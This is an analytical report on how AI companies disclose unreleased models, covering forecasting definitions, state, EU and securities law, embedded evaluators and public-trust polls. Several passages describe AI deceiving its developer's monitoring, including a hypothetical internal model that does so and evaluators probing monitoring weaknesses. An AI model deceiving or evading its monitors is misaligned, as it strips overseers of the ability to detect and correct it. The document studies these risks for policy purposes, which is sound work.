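Forecasters also have to decide what they are predicting. "When will AI be able to do this?" can mean when a company first has a model that can do it, when the company announces this, or when ordinary customers can use the model. Anthropic had a model with abilities like those of Mythos by 24 February 2026, when its staff began using an early version. It announced these abilities on 7 April, and ordinary customers could use a model with similar abilities from 9 June. The answer to a question with a deadline of 30 April could therefore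 depend on which date counts.

In August 2026, for example, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) predicted when Google's Gemini 4 would arrive. It later graded the forecast on general availability, which came on 13 October, five months before the forecast's 10th percentile. FutureSearch had therefore given less than a 10% chance to a date that early. Kavukcuoglu had announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September. If the question had counted the announcement, the answer would have been 13 days earlier and the forecast slightly more wrong.

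Thirteen days matter much more when a question has a deadline. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that Google would launch Gemini 4 by the end of September. The usual penalty, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If only a general release counts as a launch, the answer is no and the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01, which is very good. If an announcement is enough, the answer is yes and the penalty is 0.9², or 0.81, which is terrible.

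Anyone comparing two forecasts of "Gemini 4" or "superhuman coders" should check how each question is worded before concluding that the forecasters disagree. Lifland and Jurkovic asked when a company would develop a superhuman coder internally. If a company first has one in November 2027 and releases it three months later, their question resolves in 2027, but a question about public access resolves in 2028.

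No single wording is best for every purpose. Somebody worried about AI speeding up AI research should count the internal date, since a company can use a model for research without selling it. General release matters more for effects on office jobs. However, the judges may not learn the internal date until long after the deadline, if ever. Counting announcements makes the answer easy to check but lets the company choose the date.

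### Does competition keep the gap short?

Buck and Anders argue that outsiders currently lose little by not seeing unreleased models. If OpenAI withheld its best model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, a rival would probably release something as good in the meantime. Insiders also know less than people imagine. Most of their secrets concern their own company, and even the people who built ChatGPT were surprised by how the public reacted to it. Buck thought he knew enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions.

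Several events in 2026 fit this view. GPT-6 Astra's release lag was only 27 days, and Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. Google apparently left Gemini 3.5 Pro unreleased because it wasn't far enough ahead of models already on sale, so a long delay before release doesn't necessarily mean that a model is far ahead of those already available.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. If Google's internal progress is steady, an outsider who extends its public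 trend should be wrong by only a fixed number of weeks, unless Google starts holding models back for longer.

On 29 November, however, Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) as a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. AI could be doing a lot of the work without having raised the overall pace much, or the situation could have changed since October. The report deserves more weight than an interview, but a forecaster who had relied on the report alone might now be less confident that Google's trend will continue in a straight line.

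The evidence from Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the view that outsiders lose little. In the spring, Anthropic calculated that Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, was about 1 point above the trend of its earlier models, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview, which was not generally available, was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead of it. Anyone who plotted only the generally available Claude models would have seen no change of pace.

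In November, METR published the results of more than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

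Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled out an explanation that the public models had left open, that the company had made one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise carried on at the old rate. The newest internal score raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing on their own AI as ordinary users do. If that is even roughly right, a company can do far more than its customers with the same model, and no index of models will capture the difference.

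Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Buck and Anders had also described how the gap could grow again. If a company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, the company has less reason to release its best models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which would meet part of this condition. But Anthropic doesn't seem to be solidly ahead, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests within weeks. The essay's argument about competition also leaves out safety. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra because of hacking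 risks, which a rival's progress doesn't remove.

When progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months hides more of it. At 14 points a year, a 2.5-month gap is worth about 3 points, and at twice that pace it is worth about 6. Competition seems to have kept the gap to months rather than years, but in 2026 a few months were enough to hide a change of pace at one of the leading companies.

Some well-informed people didn't expect progress to speed up as much as it did. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He has little sympathy, because he thinks outsiders had been told and hadn't believed it. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and people inside the companies had been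 warning loudly that progress was getting faster.

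## What the law and outside assessors require before launch

The main laws on advanced AI require companies to tell the public about a model when they release it, and to tell officials privately about some of the risks from models they use internally. They don't require companies to publish what their internal models can do. That information would have made it easier to judge insiders' warnings that AI progress was speeding up.

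### California's SB 53

California became the first American state to pass such a law when it enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

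A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A system card can contain all of this. Because the report can come out with the model, the law does not require developers to disclose the release date in advance.

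A lot depends on the word "deploy", which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company doesn't deploy a model by publishing its proof of a theorem, letting staff use it or lending it to a testing institute. Project Glasswing probably counted as deployment, because the partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own software. An anonymous test model on Arena is a harder case, because visitors can use it for real work but the company could argue that it is there mainly for evaluation.

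California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company could perhaps describe its internal models as a group without naming them. Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

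Legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing risk assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

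The public does get one document that covers internal models, the framework that every large developer must publish to explain how it manages catastrophic risks. But a framework describes a company's policy, not any particular model, and the policy may be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied all the others' best practices would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice than they promise.

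Two other parts of SB 53 apply before release. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban covers a safety notice about an unreleased model, but not an exaggerated claim about mathematics or a launch date.

The other requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, even if the model is internal. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face break-in may well have fallen outside the definition, because it caused no known injury or billion-dollar loss. Incident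 reports are confidential too. From 2027 the state will send the legislature and governor a yearly report on them, without company names.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, defends its light touch as a first step. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules. But the guide also concludes that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

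### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, so older summaries of RAISE may describe duties that no longer exist.

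The amended text, on the New York State Senate website, uses California's definition of "deploy" and requires the same public report at release. Large developers also send the same confidential summaries about internal use, but they need the New York regulator's agreement for any schedule other than quarterly. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years identifying the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its models.

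Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set the audits to begin in 2028. It gave the auditor access to unredacted documents and required the company to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The public would then learn whether an outside auditor thinks the company follows the law, but not necessarily anything about a particular internal model.

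### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, and signing its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

European officials may hear of a model earlier than American officials. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. A company that has signed the code must then give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on the European market. The code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the report to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing and evaluating other models.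 The report can therefore reveal internal use, but mostly after it has happened. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

The public sees less, because the code requires signatories to publish a summary of a model report only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model that never goes on sale. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If an internal model writes the training data for a commercial chatbot, a regulator might call it essential to the chatbot and the company might disagree.

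CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's. For unreleased models, though, the wider coverage mainly benefits officials.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company discloses | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (SB 53, RAISE) | Deployment to third parties | Uses, restrictions, release date; risk tests if the developer is large | Everyone | The report, with redactions |
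| Internal-use summary (SB 53, RAISE) | Every three months, or another schedule | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | A state office | Nothing |
| Incident report (SB 53, RAISE) | A critical safety incident | The date, what happened and why it qualifies | A state office | At most, anonymous combined figures |
| Notification (EU AI Act) | The company learns that a model will pass 10^25 calculations | That the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Usually nothing at this stage |
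| Model report (EU code) | Placing the model on the EU market | Risks, safeguards and uses | AI Office | Sometimes a summary |

### The federal government

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. CSIS says Mythos Preview led the White House to consider requiring a government review before release. The executive order that followed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials may therefore know a good deal about a coming model before the public hears anything about it.

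A federal law could also override the state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. The draft would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would also add oversight by making independent assessment compulsory, the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes. California's legislators introduced their own bills in December without waiting for Congress, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on one of them.

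### What securities law adds

Anthropic now has public shareholders, as Google's parent company has had for years, so it must also follow rules that protect investors. These rules apply to sales forecasts as much as to AI models, whether or not a model is dangerous.

Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", stops a listed company from giving important news to favoured investors first. If a chief executive tells a fund manager that the next model is ready, the company must tell everyone at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the remark was a slip. The rule doesn't cover people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a listed company can still show an unreleased model to testers and partners on those terms.

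Another rule, 10b-5, forbids false statements about important facts, and half-truths that mislead investors. It doesn't create a general duty to disclose, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone doesn't break the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A company that says nothing about a powerful internal model is usually safe under this rule, but it may not be if it falsely tells investors that its best model is already on sale.

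Courts decide whether a fact about a possible event, such as a launch, is important by weighing both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. For example, a 20% chance of a model that would add $50 billion to a company's value is worth $10 billion on average, while a 90% chance of one that would add $100 million is worth only $90 million. Courts don't literally do this calculation, but it shows why investors might need to know about an uncertain model and not about a nearly finished one that would add much less value.

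American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. If the registration document for that sale contains a seriously misleading statement, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A claim about a model therefore carries more legal risk in that document than in a blog post.

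The company also has to be careful about what it says around the sale, because regulators may treat an exciting announcement as an attempt to promote the shares outside the official documents. It can still give customers the factual information it ordinarily does. This may be why Alpöge discussed the timing of his Riemann proof with Anthropic's leaders. For a few weeks around a listing, a lack of news about new models is weak evidence that there aren't any.

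### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple advertised AI features for Siri before it had finished them. In June 2024 it demonstrated a version of the voice assistant that could draw on a person's messages and emails and carry out tasks in different apps. It used these features to advertise the iPhone 16 that autumn, then postponed them in March 2025.

Customers and shareholders then brought separate lawsuits in California. The customers alleged that they had paid for phones with features that didn't exist. The shareholders alleged that Apple had misled them about how long the features would take to build, and that it had no working prototype when it showed them in June 2024.

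Customers who sue mainly have to show that the advertising would mislead a reasonable buyer, and a company can lose such a case even if it was honest. Shareholders who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A delay alone isn't enough, because ambitious projects often run late.

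Most disclosures about unreleased AI models carry less risk of a lawsuit than Apple's did. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in 2025, it said that customers wouldn't get a model that good for months, so nobody could reasonably have bought a subscription expecting to use it that summer. Apple, by contrast, had named the features, shown them working and tied them to a phone that was on sale. Google's promise of Gemini 3.5 Pro "next month" is somewhere in between, since it gave a name and a date but didn't ask people to pay for that model in advance. Because a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, lawyers have a good reason to delete a launch month from a draft announcement.

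### What researchers want companies to disclose

Neither securities law nor the safety laws require a company to publish a description of each model that its staff use. Stix et al. and Charnock et al. have each proposed ways to fill this gap.

Stix and colleagues recommend that a company write a system card before it deploys a model internally. The card would cover the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and the company would share it and detailed safety documents with a selected group, such as cleared staff and government agencies. They suggest that the government could offer help with energy supplies and security in return. They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could often include internal use. That reading doesn't work for SB 53 or RAISE, whose definitions of the word require a third party.

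Charnock and colleagues divide their proposed disclosures into four categories and give the likely objections to each.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The share of internal AI use that goes to internal models | Reveals strategy and could spur rivals to automate faster | Publish rough figures; give exact ones to regulators, or to others under a confidentiality agreement |
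| Usage | The share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Exposes trade secrets and may attract criticism | Describe tasks broadly in public and in detail to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors | Could help attackers, or the model itself, avoid the safeguards | Publish general methods; share specifics through secure channels |
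| Governance | Which uses the company forbids | May reveal weak procedures and discourage companies from looking for problems | Let outsiders review procedures confidentially |

If a company can't report everything on the list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviour it watches for and its planned responses, how far its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and how much of the training process humans review. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A regular report would work better than a section in a system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model.

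Charnock and colleagues' replies to the objections about trade secrets and security are mostly persuasive, since banks and drug companies already show confidential material to inspectors. But the replies depend on giving information to officials and auditors instead of the public, so a forecaster who wants to know how far ahead the best internal model is would learn only what the company put in its public summary. Their reply about reputation is weaker, and they concede that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from disliking what it finds.

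They also admit that a report is hard to verify without access to the models, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. This assumes that somebody eventually finds out the report was misleading. Customers can test a released model against its system card, but only employees and invited outsiders can test a model that never leaves the company.

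### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from 15 October, announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

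OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed set of topics. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Visits like these can uncover things that a company's own documents leave out. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in a similar way and reported in October that it hadn't covered reinforcement learning runs when they began. METR has also published a comparison of the risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after all four gave it access to their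 most capable ones.

The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's independence. Examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Redactions described as "narrow" can also leave out important reasoning. After Anthropic cut parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, readers could see METR's conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, because METR had seen the missing evidence and doesn't sell models.

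### Amodei's proposals and the objection to them

In November Dario Amodei proposed making some of this compulsory. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for legislation that would require the leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The legislation would also let the government block dangerous training. A company whose new model was much stronger than its last would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't support a general pause.

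The waiting period would start with a company's internal use of a model, whether or not the company planned to sell it. Someone would have to decide whether a model was "much stronger", so the company would need to test it and show the results to an outsider early on. The public would learn more only if the law also required the company to announce that the wait had begun.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* in December. He meant that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The criticism has some merit. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% at one that earns $10 billion. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so that part of the plan would cost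 it less than it would cost a newcomer.

But the waiting period would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Legislators could also exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. The objection is a good reason to check whom each rule would burden, but it isn't evidence that outsiders already know enough about internal models.

### One unnamed model under these rules

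In a hypothetical case, staff at a large Californian company start using a new model on 10 January 2027. The company never names the model in public or lets customers use it. In February it publishes a proof that it credits to "an internal model". On 5 April, during ordinary work, the model deceives the company's monitoring system in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and staff notice the same day. The table assumes that the company sends California its summaries at the end of each quarter and that the assessor's agreed scope includes the model.

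| Event | California's regulator | An embedded assessor | A member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January: internal use begins | Learns nothing yet | Can learn the model's internal name, version and permissions | Learns nothing |
| 20 February: proof published | Reads the same post as everyone else | Can check which model it was and how many tries it needed | Learns that the theorem is true and that some internal model proved it |
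| 31 March: quarterly summary | Receives a summary of the risk assessment, possibly without the model's name | Can compare the summary with the tests behind it | Learns nothing |
| 5 April: the model deceives its monitors | Receives a report by 20 April | Can examine the records and publish findings, subject to redactions | May read the assessor's findings; the state's own report would be anonymous |

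The regulator learns about internal use 80 days after it began, unless the company chooses to disclose it sooner. If the amended RAISE Act also applies, New York's regulator learns of the April incident by 8 April, twelve days before California's deadline. The assessor could know far more than either regulator, but only while the company continues the arrangement.

If the company deletes the model in May, it never has to publish a transparency report. Somebody who admired the proof in February could read about the April incident in the assessor's findings and not realise that both involved the same model.

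## What is known about the effect on public trust

Pollsters have often measured general trust in AI companies, but there is much less evidence on whether people believe particular claims about unreleased models. The difference matters because someone can believe that Claude proved a theorem and still not trust Anthropic to decide how people should use Claude, or trust the company but doubt that a model they can't try is as dangerous as the company claims. There is almost no evidence on whether leaving a model unnamed or launching it late changes people's minds.

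### How many people trust AI companies

Most Americans lacked confidence in AI companies before anyone warned them about Mythos or Astra. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". The figure was the same in August 2024.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports responses to a similar question about businesses in general. Trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, but fell to 27% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, which the polling company YouGov conducted for it in late 2025.

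| Survey | When | People asked | What the question was about | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 8% "a great deal" or "quite a bit"; another 25% "some" |
| Gallup | May 2026 | 3,270 | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Anthropic | November and December 2025 | 51,993 | AI companies deciding how people develop and use AI | 15% |

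Much of the difference between Pew's 8% and Gallup's 27% comes from the answer options in each poll. If people with "some" confidence count as trusting, Pew's figure rises to 33%. Anthropic's sample is the largest but not necessarily the most accurate, because people sign up for YouGov's panel themselves, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit theirs at random. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can be very biased.

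Poll results also differ on whether people trust AI companies less than other institutions. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last, behind the federal government at 20% and independent experts at 43%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranked AI companies above the federal government, news organisations and large technology companies. But Morning Consult asked who would use AI responsibly, while Anthropic asked who should make decisions about it. A person might reasonably want officials to write the rules for AI without trusting them to use it well.

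Outside the United States, the public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in late 2025. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies had fallen by 3 percentage points worldwide, although it rose in China. That figure covers all technology companies, including many that don't develop AI models.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

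People inside an AI company expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 91% of staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports a sample of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. On average, staff thought AI could be doing 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed adults said 28%. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

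Staff can use models the public has never seen, which may explain part of this difference. Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from the groups' different experience of what AI can do. But Anthropic's staff also use AI more at work, chose to join an AI company and may profit from its success. Comparing employees who have used the unreleased models with colleagues who haven't would help show whether access matters. The study measured expectations, not trust, so the 61% of adults who didn't expect a Nobel-level discovery didn't necessarily think anyone was exaggerating.

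### Which claims people believed

No large survey seems to have measured whether people believed a specific claim about an unreleased model. The reactions of experts and reporters are the best available substitute.

| Claim | What outsiders could check at first | Early reaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | The existing mathematical literature | An expert rejected the claim and the OpenAI executive deleted it |
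| Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws (April 2026) | Very little, unless they were partners | Experts disagreed |
| Astra may have reached the Critical level (August 2026) | Almost nothing | Several people quoted in the press took the danger seriously |
| Claude raised the bound on the zeta function's zeros (August 2026) | The full proof | Mathematicians accepted it and were impressed |

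Experts agreed fastest on claims they could check themselves, both true and false. Some also drew broader conclusions about AI from the zeta function result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that it was further evidence that AI can do interesting research and not just solve problems people give it.

Experts who read the same documents about Mythos Preview disagreed about how much was hype. Outside tests narrowed the disagreement, but only after two months.

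The reaction to Astra is harder to explain, because people took the danger seriously without a proof or an outside test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quoted Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He thought a temporary pause by one company was too weak a response, and he didn't dispute the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face had become public only weeks earlier, so readers already knew that OpenAI's models could attack a real company. A known incident can make a claim about a different model easier to believe, even if the incident isn't direct evidence for the claim.

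These are the reactions of a few people whom reporters chose to quote. Aguirre's organisation was already worried about powerful AI, so his response is weak evidence of what would persuade a sceptic.

### Do vague or missed announcements change anything?

No published study seems to have isolated how vague announcements or missed release dates for AI models affect public trust. The closest research measures investors' reactions to announcements and delays of ordinary products. Hendricks and Singhal found that companies lost market value when they launched products late, but investors may have been reacting to lost sales rather than lost trust. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra found that investors ignored announcements that a company could easily take back. If the public reacts the same way, neither making nor breaking a promise to release a model "soon" would have much effect on a company's credibility.

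According to Pew, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies' use of AI didn't change between August 2024 and February 2026, although the disputes over o3, Llama 4 and Apple's delayed Siri features all arose in that period. This is only a rough test of whether the disputes affected trust. They may have made a small difference that good news cancelled out, but many people probably never heard of them. In February 2026 about half of American adults didn't use chatbots at all, and only 6% used Claude.

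Comparing polls from before and after an announcement is not enough to show its effect, because opinion can move quickly for other reasons. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in early October. If a company had published a reassuring safety report between the two polls, people could easily have attributed the change to that report.

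An experiment could do better by showing randomly chosen groups different announcements from the same imaginary company. Researchers would need to vary four things separately:

- whether the announcement names the model
- whether it gives a month, says "soon" or gives no date
- whether the company then releases the model on time, releases it late or never mentions it again
- whether the evidence is a checkable proof, an outside test or only the company's word

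Researchers would also need to ask separately whether people trust the company, whether they believe the claim, and whether they would believe the company's next warning.

The groups would have to be large. Suppose 27% of people trust a company that kept its launch date, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22% when the company misses it. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

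7.84 × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.05² ≈ 1,156 people

A study with four groups would need about 4,600 people, slightly fewer than Pew surveyed in February. It would show how people react to a single story about a company they don't know. To learn how several years of late launches affect a real company's reputation, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly.

### The worry about too many warnings

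One fear is that repeated warnings about models people never see will make the next warning easy to dismiss. A simple rule for estimating how often a source is right is

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of its past warnings and r is the number that proved correct. With no record to go on, the estimate is 1/2, or 50%.

Suppose a company issues four warnings, withholds each model from the public, and nobody sees any harm. A reader who counts all four as false alarms expects the next warning to be right only about 17% of the time. A more careful reader treats the four as unresolved and stays at 50%. The first reader may be making a serious mistake, because withholding the models may have prevented the harm. But the company can't easily prove this, and a company that exaggerated four times would have the same visible record.

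Experts' reactions give this fear some support. Critics suspected a publicity stunt over GPT-2 in 2019 and hype over Mythos Preview in 2026. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (September 2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. People who know AI only from underwhelming daily use have an understandable reason to doubt that its trajectory is terrifying.

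Polls of the general public suggest the opposite. By September 2026 people had heard months of warnings, yet 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings.

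The warnings had not made most people indifferent. But the pollsters asked about AI in general, so the polls are better evidence of fear than of trust in the people issuing the warnings. A person can fear AI because of the Hugging Face break-in or a film and still dismiss a company's safety notice.

### The worry about silence

The opposite fear is that a company will lose trust if people discover it has been hiding a powerful model. The closest thing to a test came on 24 November 2026, when Axios published insiders' accounts of much stronger unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The polls described here all predate the article, so they can't show how the public reacted to it.

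There is some evidence that evasive answers damage trust among people who follow AI closely. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticizes a television interview in which Dario Amodei was asked whether AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, and described Coxon's concerns in a way that Coxon soon disavowed. This is one critic's view, and it concerns how a company talks about risk more than whether it hides its models.

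A company may also lose trust by changing a promise, since people who remember the original have some reason to question how long the next one will last. Axios noted that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026.

The public seems to want someone other than the companies to check on AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and respondents to Anthropic's survey were nearly three times as likely to trust independent experts as AI companies. These results suggest that an outside assessor's report on an internal model would persuade more people than the company's own report, but they don't prove that secrecy reduces trust.

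A company could reduce both dangers by stating in each warning what later evidence would show the warning was wrong. It could then disclose an internal model early without asking people to take its word indefinitely.

### Jobs, data and other causes

Disclosure may matter less to most people than their jobs and privacy. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of people overall. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public relations firm Edelman, also blamed public unease on worries about employment and on unclear benefits for ordinary consumers.

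Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Among people who didn't use chatbots, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason for not using them. Park (2026) reported in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that by October concern about education and the environment had also risen, driven by young adults.

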